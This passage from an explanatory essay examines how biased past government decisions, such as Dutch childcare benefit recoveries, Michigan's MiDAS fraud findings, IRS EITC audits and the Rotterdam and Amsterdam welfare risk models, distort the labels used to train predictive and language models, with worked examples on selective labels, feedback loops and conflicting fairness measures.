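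Nationality also entered the benefit files in other ways. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax administration had kept the second nationalities of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which were irrelevant to the benefit and should have been deleted years earlier. The tax administration had also used nationality to search for organised fraud and in a model that picked out risky applications.

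Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch case involved a learned model, which was trained on past examples of correct and incorrect applications to score new ones for risk. Staff manually checked the applications with the highest scores. How much of the scandal the model caused is disputed. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) treats it as central and argues that it built discrimination into the choice of whom to investigate. But some of the most notorious cases began when officials suspected a childminding agency and stopped the benefits of all its customers, which did not require a risk score. The model could send a family's file to an official, but the all-or-nothing rule and the burden of proof turned a missing receipt into an €11,000 debt. The model probably made the harm more unequal, while most of the harm's severity came from policy.

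### A second set of labels

Over 69,000 people applied to the Dutch compensation programme, and the government had assessed them all by the end of 2025. Those it recognised as victims received at least €30,000, and €40,400 on average, according to a February 2026 letter in Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's publication service. Many are still waiting for further damages. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) reports more than 20,000 claims by June and an expected total of about 26,000. The government aims to finish by the end of 2027. It has moved parents out of the queue for one committee because clearing that queue would have taken another ten to twenty years.

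The compensation decisions are themselves disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. The programme had recognised these parents as victims because the tax administration couldn't show that it had written to them before stopping their benefit. Old mailing records are now available. The state secretary, Sandra Palmen, rejects NRC's account as incorrect and incomplete. She says the records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent answered it.

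Palmen also explains in the letter that the disputed cases can't be counted from existing records because officials never recorded non-response as a separate reason for compensation. Officials looked for signs of biased treatment, such as stopping the benefit without an individual assessment, demanding too many documents or cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity. They gave the most weight to the parent's own account. Identifying the disputed cases would require repeating every assessment, which Palmen has ruled out because it would cause parents more uncertainty and delay.

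That may well be the right way to treat the parents, but it means the corrected files also reflect an incentive. The original decisions came from an agency determined to find fraud, and the later ones came from a programme that wanted to restore trust and had promised not to reopen its decisions. If a training team replaced the first set of labels with the second, it would remove a great deal of injustice from the data but still lack a reliable record of which parents had broken the rules.

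### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan introduced its unemployment insurance system, MiDAS, in October 2013, and for nearly two years used it to decide fraud cases without staff. The software looked for conflicts between what claimants and employers had reported. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread earnings evenly over a longer period, in this case three months, and so reported conflicts that did not exist. It then sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. Claimants who did not answer within ten days could automatically receive a finding of fraud and a penalty of four times the disputed amount.

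The state agency later reviewed about 22,400 of the fully automated findings and reversed 93% of them. In a wider review, it also reversed about 44% of the findings in which staff had taken some part. Human involvement helped, but a training team that kept only the human-reviewed cases would still have had fraud labels that were wrong nearly half the time. Michigan refunded money to claimants and in 2022 agreed to a $20 million settlement. Official labels rarely have a measured error rate, and the agency could measure this one only by reviewing the cases again.

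### Asylum, detention and arrests

Asylum files have a different problem, because the outcome can depend heavily on who decides the case. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared US immigration judges who worked in the same court and heard applicants of the same nationality. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Differences between the cases are very unlikely to explain a gap that large. The figures are two decades old, so they illustrate the problem but may not describe today's courts.

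If those two judges had decided equal numbers of cases, a model trained on both would learn a grant rate of 46.5%, although neither judge granted asylum at that rate. If the files also named the judge, the model could learn each judge's habits instead. An official couldn't tell from either result whether a particular Colombian applicant qualifies for asylum.

Workload targets may add to the variation. From 2018 to 2021, the US Justice Department expected each immigration judge to complete 700 cases a year. A judge short of time may refuse to postpone a hearing for an applicant who is still looking for a lawyer or waiting for documents from abroad. The written decision would then correctly describe the evidence as thin. It is hard to establish how often this happened, because the file doesn't contain the evidence the applicant would have brought.

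US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) directly changed the output of a risk assessment tool it used in detention decisions. The tool weighed a person's ties to the community, criminal history and other facts, and recommended detention or release. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had removed the option to recommend release, so the tool could only recommend detention or pass the case to a supervisor. In New York, ICE released about 47% of the people it rated low-risk before mid-2017 and about 3% afterwards, according to figures obtained by the New York Civil Liberties Union.

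ICE itself rated all of the people arrested in New York low-risk, so they had not become more dangerous. A model trained on the later files would learn that low-risk people belong in detention. A federal court ordered ICE to stop the practice in New York in 2020, but there is no public sign that the agency revised the recommendations already on file.

Dutch immigration and visa files carry a related risk. Van Schie and colleagues list a profiling system at the immigration service that used company owners' birthplaces and nationalities until 2022, and a visa system at the foreign ministry that used applicants' nationality and gender. If closer checks led to more refusals, the files from those years would make the favoured nationalities look safer than they were.

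Criminal records depend on where police choose to look. The US government's *Criminal Victimization, 2022* estimates that victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police. Drug offences usually have no victim to report them, so records of them depend even more on policing. *The War on Marijuana in Black and White* (American Civil Liberties Union, 2013) found that Black Americans were 3.7 times as likely as white Americans to be arrested for possessing marijuana, although the two groups used it at similar rates. A model trained to predict arrest would learn that difference, and an official who read its output as a prediction of offending would be badly misled. Records of tax audits, and of welfare investigations in cities such as Rotterdam and Amsterdam, also depend on whom the agency chose to examine.

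### When the incentive is lawful policy

Some of an agency's aims are legitimate and shouldn't be treated as contamination, because legislatures set priorities that officials are supposed to follow. Australia's fortnightly income rules are an example. According to Whiteford's article in Austaxpolicy, governments have amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage claimants to take part-time and casual work. A model trained on correct decisions under those rules would, and should, learn an incentive that parliament chose openly.

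Files also preserve knowledge that no manual contains. An experienced investigator may recognise a forged payslip from its layout, and an asylum judge who has heard hundreds of cases from one region may know which documents people there can realistically obtain. Discarding past decisions would lose this knowledge. Even a programme with a bad savings target can find genuine overpayments.

A state's records can also include rulings that correct its mistakes. Australia's administrative tribunal, which reviews benefit decisions, repeatedly rejected income averaging while Robodebt was running. But there were few such rulings and hundreds of thousands of debts, so the debts would dominate training if each document counted equally. Someone would have to give the rulings more weight, or use them to remove the decisions they contradict. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that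 significant rulings reach the head of the Department of Social Services and senior officials at the agency that pays benefits, and that the tribunal's successor publish them.

An agency may not know which of its practices are lawful when it trains the model. In 2018, a careful team in Australia could have cited the Ombudsman's conclusion that Robodebt complied with the law, and a Dutch team could have cited years of rulings from the country's highest administrative court in favour of all-or-nothing recovery. Both teams would have had reasonable grounds for keeping decisions made under these policies in their training data, but by the end of 2019 both would have needed to remove them.

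## What does a model learn when the label is a past decision?

A model trained on an agency's past decisions can mislead even if the agency first deletes every decision that a court has ruled unlawful. The model estimates how likely the agency was to record a problem, given what is in the file. That can differ considerably from the chance that there really was a problem, depending on whom the agency examined, what its examiners wrote down and what it had chosen to look for. The best evidence comes from the IRS, which audited Black taxpayers at roughly three to five times the rate of other taxpayers, even though it did not record anyone's race. Researchers used randomly chosen audits to trace much of that gap to what the IRS had chosen to look for.

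### The probability of a finding

Take all the benefit claims whose files have the same contents, x. Let W = 1 if a claim really is wrong, E = 1 if the agency examined it, and R = 1 if the file records an error. The agency wants to know P(W = 1 | x), the share of these claims that are wrong. Training on the recorded label moves the model towards P(R = 1 | x) instead. If the agency counts every unexamined claim as correct, that is

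$$P(R=1 \mid x) = P(E=1 \mid x) \times \left[\, s\,p + f\,(1-p) \,\right]$$

where p is the share of examined claims that are wrong, s is the share of those wrong claims that examiners catch, and f is the share of correct claims that they mistakenly record as wrong.

Suppose the agency examines 10% of the claims and 30% of those are wrong. Its examiners catch 80% of the wrong ones and fault 10% of the correct ones. They therefore record an error in 31% of the claims they examine (0.24 + 0.07), or 3.1% of all claims, and the model learns that rate. If 4% of the unexamined claims are also wrong, the true rate is 6.6%. The learned rate doesn't depend on that 4%, so a larger model or more files of the same kind would only bring the estimate closer to 3.1%.

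The formula represents two kinds of error. The term P(E = 1 | x) reflects who was examined, while s and f reflect how examiners recorded what they found. US tax audits show how recording goes wrong in both directions. The IRS conducts most audits by post, and if the taxpayer doesn't reply, it generally disallows the item in question. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that silence doesn't necessarily mean the person was ineligible. Examiners also miss a great deal. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that adjusting statistically for undetected errors raises the estimate of tax lost each year to individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion.

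A third error is choosing the wrong target, which could happen even if perfect examiners checked everyone. Suppose one taxpayer has certainly overclaimed $500, while another has a 10% chance of having hidden $20,000 in tax. A model that predicts the chance of any error ranks the first taxpayer higher, while a model that predicts the expected amount ranks the second higher, because 10% of $20,000 is $2,000.

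### Two groups with the same error rate

Suppose two groups have 10,000 people each, and 5% of the people in each group have an error in their claims. The agency checks 20% of group A and 5% of group B, choosing people at random within each group. The last column shows what happens if the agency instead chooses the 500 people in group B based on tip-offs.

| | Group A, random checks | Group B, random checks | Group B, tip-offs |
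|---|---|---|---|
| People with an error | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| People examined | 2,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Errors found | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| Rate learned if unexamined people count as correct | 1% | 0.25% | 0.75% |
| Rate learned from examined people only | 5% | 5% | 15% |

When checks are random within each group, a model that counts unexamined people as correct makes group A look four times as risky as group B, only because group A is checked more often. Training only on examined people gives both groups the correct rate of 5%.

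With tip-offs, training only on examined people creates a bias in the opposite direction. Group B looks three times as risky as group A, because its checks went to people somebody already suspected. A team that counted unexamined people as correct would still rate group A as riskier, at 1% against 0.75%. Two teams could therefore train on the same files and disagree about which group to investigate, even though neither group is worse.

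A standard correction gives more weight to people who were less likely to be examined. Each person examined in group A would count as five people, and each person examined in group B as twenty. With random checks, this gives the correct figure of 500 errors in each group. With tip-offs, it gives 1,500 errors in group B, three times the true number. The weights work only if the files contain whatever led the agency to choose those people.

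When a language model is fine-tuned on whole case files, the examined files include letters asking for documents, the claimant's replies and an investigator's notes. If unexamined files count as correct, the model could do well in training simply by recognising this paperwork. It would then be of little use on new claims, which have no such paperwork yet. This is an inference, not a published result.

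### Why the missing labels are hard to recover

Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the selective labels problem for machine learning in 2017, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Medical researchers had long known a version of it called verification bias, in which only patients whom doctors send for a definitive test get a confirmed diagnosis. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples from child welfare, policing, hiring and financial auditing.

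The usual example is bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that when a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned to court or committed another crime. Missing outcomes are easier to recover in benefit and tax files, because an unexamined tax return is already right or wrong and an examiner could still check it, whereas a detained defendant never had the chance to abscond.

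Judges also notice things that never reach the data, such as a defendant's manner in court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this as an added difficulty. Its exact estimates assume that the recorded facts account for who was selected and that every kind of case had some chance of selection. The second assumption is needed because an agency that has never audited a retired teacher with one pension has no results to reweight for that group. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data contain everything the decision-maker saw.

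Comparing officials can recover some of the missing information. If cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, a lenient judge releases people whom a strict judge would have detained, and their behaviour gives some idea of how the people the strict judge detained would have behaved if released. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea but calls the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong. The comparison can't show how people whom every judge detains would have behaved.

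### When the model chooses the next cases

The bias can sustain itself if the agency uses the model to choose whom to check and then retrains it on the results. In the example with random checks, the agency makes 2,500 checks a year and the model scores the groups at 1% and 0.25%. If the agency divides next year's checks in proportion to those scores, group A again gets 2,000 and group B 500. The agency again finds about 100 errors in group A and 25 in group B, so the retrained model gives the same scores. The agency could repeat this for decades without learning that the groups have the same error rate. If it instead uses all 2,500 checks on group A because that group scores higher, it finds about 125 errors there and none in group B, and the next model scores group B at zero.

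*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for police patrols. It represents two neighbourhoods by red and black balls in an urn. Each day an officer draws a ball, visits the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn, which makes a return visit more likely.

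When the neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the long-run share of visits is random, and its distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely. When the rates differ even slightly, patrols eventually concentrate on the neighbourhood with the higher rate. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the second neighbourhood's share of visits tends to 100%, although a share proportional to its crime rate would be about 52%.

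Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop, because they enter the data no matter where the officer is sent. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, if reports and the officer's own discoveries have equal weight, the 10% neighbourhood gets about 46% of visits, close to its fair share. If discoveries have 90% of the weight, it gets about 38%. The equivalent for a benefits agency would be errors that come to light without an investigation, such as those that claimants correct on their own forms.

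The officer in the simple urn model counts crimes but ignores how many visits it took to find them. An agency that knows how many people it examined can instead calculate errors per check. Using that rate would break the loop in the example when checks are random, but not when they follow tip-offs. Ensign and colleagues also describe a more realistic simulation by Lum and Isaac (2016), who ran the policing software PredPol on drug crime in Oakland, California. They compared its predictions with an estimate, based on public health data, of where drug users lived. As discoveries fed back into the software, it repeatedly sent officers to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved away from the estimated pattern of drug use.

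### The gap in US tax audits

The most thorough test of this on state records concerns the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a credit for low- and middle-income workers that is paid as a refund if it exceeds the tax they owe. About a fifth of US taxpayers claim it. In 2014, an automated system called the Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited. In many of these audits, the IRS held the refund until the taxpayer sent proof.

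Elzayn and colleagues studied 148 million returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits. Since the IRS doesn't record race, they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and neighbourhood. Suppose that 12% of people are Black, and that Black people are twice as likely as others to have a taxpayer's first name, three times as likely to have her surname and five times as likely to live in her neighbourhood. The odds that she is Black rise from 12:88 by a factor of 30, which makes the probability about 80%. This calculation assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race. That isn't quite true, but the racial gap in audit rates remained when the team used neighbourhoods alone.

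The researchers turned these probabilities into audit rates in two ways. One counts the woman as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one:

$$\text{audit rate for Black taxpayers} = \frac{\sum_i b_i Y_i}{\sum_i b_i}$$

Here bᵢ is the probability that taxpayer i is Black, and Yᵢ is 1 if the IRS audited the return. The other method fits a straight line through audit rates at different values of b and takes the difference between the line's values at b = 0 and b = 1. Elzayn and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the true gap lies between the two results. They tested the conditions on about 2.5 million taxpayers they matched to North Carolina voter records, in which people state their own race. The conditions held for taxpayers as a whole and for EITC claimants, although the evidence was weaker for people who didn't claim the credit.

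The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. On the lower estimate, it audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which attracts more audits, but this difference explained only part of the gap. Among claimants, the IRS still audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims and received 43% of EITC audits, according to Fortune (2024).

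### Random audits and the choice of target

The ordinary audit files could not explain the gap because they cover only the people the IRS had chosen to audit. The researchers therefore used 71,878 research audits from 2010 to 2014. The IRS selects returns for these audits at random, though it samples some types of taxpayer more heavily than others, and examiners check each return almost line by line. After weighting to correct for the uneven sampling, the findings describe the whole population.

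Black EITC claimants tended to underreport more tax than other claimants, but at every level of underreporting, the IRS audited Black claimants more often. To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues treated the EITC returns among the research audits as a small population whose true errors they knew. They ranked these returns in several ways and simulated auditing the top 1.45%, the share of EITC returns that the IRS audited in 2014.

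| How the returns are ranked | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Ranking people by overclaimed credits produced a gap close to the real one, but ranking them by total unpaid tax reversed the gap. The two prediction models learned from the same random audits and differed only in their target, so a difference in whom the IRS had examined can't explain the reversal.

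The two targets identify different mistakes. An overclaimed credit usually involves a child whom the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim, perhaps because the child lived elsewhere for most of the year. These errors were more common among Black claimants, possibly because the rules fit married couples better than other families. The largest amounts of unpaid tax came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and few of them were Black. An overclaimed credit can't exceed the maximum credit, which was $6,143 for the EITC in 2014, but hidden income has no such limit.

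The choice of target doesn't explain the whole gap. If the IRS had known exactly who had overclaimed credits, the difference in audit rates would still have been 1.08 percentage points, instead of 1.96. Imperfect prediction seems to widen the gap. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a child belongs to a taxpayer, and those records more often lack the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers. Missing details in one agency's records can therefore make an honest father look suspicious to another agency.

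Overclaimed credits are cheaper to pursue, which may help to explain why the IRS favoured them. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income cost about $370 in staff time, against $23 for other EITC returns, so targeting total unpaid tax instead would raise the cost of these audits nearly tenfold. But returns selected by predicted unpaid tax had an average of $10,164 in underreporting, compared with $5,952 for those selected by predicted overclaims, and this gain far exceeded the extra cost. Still, an agency with a fixed number of trained examiners would have to conduct fewer audits, at least at first.

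These are simulations, and the details of the IRS's own selection system are confidential. Research audits also miss some errors, though Elzayn and colleagues expect this to matter mostly among the very rich. GAO reports that the IRS is piloting AI to choose research audits, which may change the benchmark. These audits will remain a sound benchmark only if every return keeps some chance of selection and the IRS knows that chance.

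### What the IRS changed

The IRS commissioner acknowledged the racial gap in May 2023. In a letter that LA Focus News quotes, he told senators that the agency was considering "optimizing on broader tax issues rather than focusing on EITC overclaims". A Treasury advisory group, the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024), concluded that outside pressure to crack down on overpayments had influenced how officials set the audit algorithms.

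In 2024, the IRS began using a new EITC scoring model within its existing Dependent Database. It also cut new EITC audits by 53% in a year, from 183,607 to 86,521, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the IRS watchdog. The cut spares many Black taxpayers an audit, but it wouldn't by itself change the ratio between the audit rates of Black and other claimants.

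The IRS also planned two machine-learning pilots with different targets. One predicts whether a taxpayer qualifies for refundable credits, which is close to the old target. The other looks for false business expenses, in line with the research by Elzayn and colleagues. TIGTA found that the IRS had set no goal for reducing the gap, and the IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. The IRS doesn't appear to have published the gap under the new scoring model.

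By 2026 the IRS was relying more on past audits to choose new ones. *Money* describes an AI tool, trained on historical audit data, that scores each return for risk before a person reviews it. The tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes reports that TIGTA has urged the IRS to make more use of audit results in its selection models, because too many audits end with no change to the tax owed. Using the results this way could reduce the number of such audits, but it would also create the feedback loop that Ensign and colleagues describe, unless the random audits carry enough weight in training.

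Outsiders can see little of how this works. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, up from 10 in 2022, and more than half were too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. The IRS's research group had lost 63 people who worked on AI. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IRS had hundreds of uses by September 2026 and had not assessed the risks of some. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026) reports that in November an official described a pilot of an AI agent for the later stages of potential fraud cases. None of this establishes that the IRS has fine-tuned a language model on audit files.

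### Are decisions the best evidence of the law?

A defender of training on past decisions could reply that people have to interpret laws to apply them. To claim a child for the EITC, a taxpayer must have lived with that child for more than half the year, and someone has to decide what counts as living together when parents share custody. Past decisions may be the best evidence of what the rule means.

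This is a good reply for reasoned rulings on points of law. If a tribunal decides that nights at a grandmother's house count, the ruling applies equally to families who never appealed. Selective labels distort estimates of how often something happens, but they matter much less when a ruling states its rule openly. A model trained on such rulings could learn something the statute doesn't spell out.

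A model trained on officials' choices of whom to audit learns nothing about the law, because an official who opens an audit hasn't decided that the taxpayer owes anything. A disallowance issued because nobody answered a letter is not much better as evidence of what the law requires, since no one has applied the rule to the facts.

Most casework falls between these cases, and agreement among officials is a useful test there. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in missing outcomes with the experts' decisions wherever the experts consistently agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tests a related method in simulations where outcomes are known only for the cases a person chose to take up, as happens when staff screen calls to a child-protection hotline. Combining experts' decisions with observed outcomes gave the best results except when the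 experts agreed with one another and were wrong.

Agreement among past decisions is evidence of what the law requires only when officials reached it independently, after looking at the facts, and when a claimant who disagreed had a realistic chance of overturning the decision. Even then, it is evidence only of the law as it stood when they decided. State records contain plenty of agreement that doesn't meet these conditions, including the Robodebt debts and the Dutch childcare benefit recoveries.

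## What happened when welfare agencies trained risk models on past investigations?

Rotterdam and Amsterdam each trained a model on their own past welfare investigations to help choose whom to investigate next, and each later dropped it. Rotterdam's model gave higher risk scores to young people, women, parents and people with poor Dutch, and it was only about 50% better at finding problems than random selection. Amsterdam tried hard to make its model fair. The city corrected a bias against applicants with non-Western nationalities, then found a bias against Dutch applicants when it used the model on live cases. Britain still runs a model of this kind on advance payments of Universal Credit, and in November 2026 it was testing another to choose claims for review. These models produce risk scores rather than text, but their labels came from the same kind of casework that an agency would use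 to fine-tune a language model.

### Rotterdam's training set

Rotterdam has about 30,000 people on welfare, and every year it checks whether some of them are still entitled to their benefits. From 2017 to 2021 it used a model it had built with the consulting firm Accenture to choose many of the people it checked. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom that investigated the model with *WIRED* magazine, spent nearly two years getting the code and the trained model from the city. Rotterdam refused to release the training data, but it sent a web file with charts of the data that turned out to contain the actual rows, without names or labels.

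Figures from Lighthouse Reports imply that the training set covered about 12,700 people, all of whom the city had already investigated. The label recorded whether the investigator had found a breach of the rules, deliberate or accidental, so someone who hid a job got the same label as someone who forgot to report a new flatmate.

Recipients must report changes in their finances and living situation. Rotterdam wanted to catch unreported changes early, before people built up debts. An honest mistake matters as much as a lie for that purpose, so the city grouped the two together. But the score could then only estimate the chance of some irregularity, and people with high scores could face a fraud investigation. Some investigations included home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

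The training set included people the city had picked at random, people it had investigated after anonymous tips, and whole groups covered by "theme" investigations, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. In later years it also included people selected by the model itself. About half of the people in the training set had a recorded breach, compared with about 21% of those picked at random. This is an example of the selective labels problem, and the random sample makes it possible to measure its size.

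The training set also included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880. Age was still the most influential input, with nearly three times the effect of the next one. The model gave some of its highest scores to young people, though it had very little evidence about them.

### How the model scored people

The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, relationship history, debts and records of appointments with the city. About 20 concerned language, including a code for which of 265 languages the person spoke. Many people had the code 0, and the city admitted it didn't know what this meant. Other inputs came from caseworkers' opinions, including comments on a person's attitude and physical appearance.

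Rotterdam's model used gradient-boosted decision trees, as did the model that won the Dutch fertility competition. Each tree is a series of up to nine questions about a person, such as whether the person is a woman or how long they have lived at their address, and the answers lead to a number. Training builds the trees one after another so that each reduces the errors left by those before it. Rotterdam's model added up the numbers from 500 trees and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1. The city ranked everyone by score, treated the top tenth as high-risk and typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 people a year.

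Rotterdam built a new model every year to include the latest investigations, according to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of Dutch government algorithms. Each model had helped to choose the cases that the next one learned from, so the city risked a feedback loop. The random checks would have weakened any such loop, but nobody seems to have measured whether one developed.

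### Changing one trait at a time

Lighthouse Reports tested whether the model responds to gender itself by making two copies of the training data, listing everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and running both through the model. Each person's other details stayed the same, so any difference in scores came from gender. Comparing the average scores of men and women in the original data couldn't have shown this, because the women might be younger, and the model scores young people higher. The reporters repeated the test for all the inputs, changing several at once when they described the same thing, and then for combinations of traits.

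| Groups compared | How much likelier the first was to be in the high-risk group |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.25 times |
| People with poor Dutch and people with good Dutch | 2.2 times |
| Mothers with money problems and men with the opposite traits | Almost 3 times |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | More than 5 times |

The method can also show that a trait matters less than it seems to. Parents were about 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data as a whole. When the reporters gave everyone one child and left their other details unchanged, the figure was 1.09. Most of the excess therefore came from things that tend to go with having children, such as a past relationship. Gender mattered more than it seemed to. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only gender produced a gap of almost 0.02, because women's other traits partly offset its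 effect.

Rotterdam's internal evaluation found that the model was 50% better at predicting fraud than random selection. If random checks find a breach in 21% of cases, the model would find 315 breaches per 1,000 investigations instead of 210. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results for Lighthouse Reports, called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh, since a welfare department might value another 105 cases, but the other 685 people would still have gone through an investigation that found no breach.

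The audit doesn't show that the model was wrong about women or migrants more often than about others. Without the labels, the reporters couldn't compare the scores with what investigators had found in each group. Some groups may break the reporting rules more often, perhaps because the rules are harder to follow for someone with poor Dutch or an unstable home. Changing one trait can also create unlikely profiles, such as a man over 60 with a young child. The results mostly held up when the reporters repeated the tests on artificial data. Rotterdam accepted the results and said its own tests had found similar bias.

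The city had written code to check whether the model selected too many people of a given age, gender or district, but confirmed that it had not used that code. It changed the model's inputs four times, stopped using the model in 2021 and then tried to design a better one. It abandoned the redesign because it couldn't rule out that inputs such as language skills were proxies for origin. According to the register entry, the algorithm did not process age, but this is hard to reconcile with the model file, where age had more influence than any other input.

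### Amsterdam tries to do better

Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, screened new welfare applications. Staff normally read each application and sent doubtful ones to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city wanted the model to take over this first sorting. It hoped to investigate fewer people, reject a larger share of those it investigated, and treat vulnerable groups more fairly than its staff did.

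The city chose a kind of model that shows how much each input adds to a score, and gave it only 15 inputs. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, these covered the applicant's address and housing, income, assets and any earlier welfare claims. The model had no direct information on gender, nationality or ethnic background.

The labels, which came from past cases, were weaker than the design. They recorded whether an application was "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted to Lighthouse Reports that staff could interpret that term subjectively. A model trained on such labels learns which applications made officials suspicious. More than 50% of the training examples were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas staff flagged only about 7% of people in their ordinary work.

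That difference affects what a score means. Amsterdam flagged any application that scored above 0.56. Suppose exactly half the training examples were investigation-worthy, against 7% of real applications, and nothing else differed. In training, a score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44. To adjust for the lower rate, one multiplies those odds by 7/93:

$$\frac{0.56}{0.44} \times \frac{0.07}{0.93} \approx 0.096$$

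Odds of 0.096 are a probability of about 9%, so an application just over the city's threshold would have had about that chance of deserving an investigation.

Before deploying the model, Amsterdam tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely as those with Western nationalities. Leaving nationality out of the inputs did not prevent the bias, presumably because housing, income and past claims differ between the groups.

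Under the old process, non-Dutch applicants seemed slightly less likely than Dutch ones to face a needless investigation, so the model had not simply copied the selection habits of the city's staff. A team that had checked only whether its officials were biased against foreigners would have had no warning of what the model went on to do.

### Why fairness measures conflict

By Amsterdam's figures, the original model was biased against non-Dutch applicants in its false positive rate and against Dutch applicants in its false discovery rate. Among applicants who did not warrant investigation, it flagged 43.88% of the non-Dutch and 25.86% of the Dutch. Among the applicants it flagged, it was wrong about 33.33% of the non-Dutch and 39.60% of the Dutch.

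Both complaints can be true because the groups had different recorded rates of investigation-worthy applications. Lighthouse Reports also gives the share of each whole group that the model flagged wrongly, 17.68% and 13.70%, and from these figures one can work out the rest:

| Per 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation-worthy and flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Investigation-worthy but missed | 243 | 261 |
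| Not investigation-worthy but flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Not investigation-worthy and left alone | 226 | 393 |

The recorded base rate, p, is about 60% for non-Dutch applicants (354 + 243) and 47% for Dutch ones. It ties the error rates together:

$$\text{FPR} = \text{TPR} \times \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{FDR}}{1-\text{FDR}}$$

FPR, FDR and TPR are the false positive, false discovery and true positive rates. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a version of this formula in 2017, during a dispute over COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. ProPublica reporters had found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Its makers replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates.

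Suppose Amsterdam's engineers had improved the model for Dutch applicants until, as with non-Dutch applicants, it caught 59% of the cases worth investigating and was wrong about one third of the people it flagged. The formula then gives a false positive rate of 26% for Dutch applicants, compared with 44% for non-Dutch applicants. Innocent non-Dutch applicants would still be much more likely to come under investigation than innocent Dutch ones.

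Lighthouse Reports treats it as certain that narrowing one gap will widen another, which is a stronger claim than the formula supports. Two groups can have the same false positive rate and the same false discovery rate if their true positive rates differ. With Amsterdam's numbers, though, matching the non-Dutch rates would mean catching 99% of the Dutch applicants who warrant investigation and only 59% of the non-Dutch ones, which few people would call fair.

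All of these numbers depend on labels that may be biased. If officials were too quick to suspect foreigners, some of the 354 non-Dutch applicants whom the model flagged "correctly" may not have deserved it. If a tenth of them did not, the number of wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants would rise from 177 to about 212 out of 531, or 40%. That is the same false discovery rate as for Dutch applicants, so the apparent bias against the Dutch would disappear. Neither the false positive rate nor the false discovery rate can reveal this kind of error, because both are calculated as if the labels were correct. Comparing how often the model flags each group doesn't require labels, but it can't show which flags were deserved.

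Amsterdam chose to equalise the percentage of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. An investigation can be frightening even when it finds nothing, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly. This choice is reasonable, but even with better data the city would still have had to decide who should bear the harm from mistakes.

### Reweighting and the pilot

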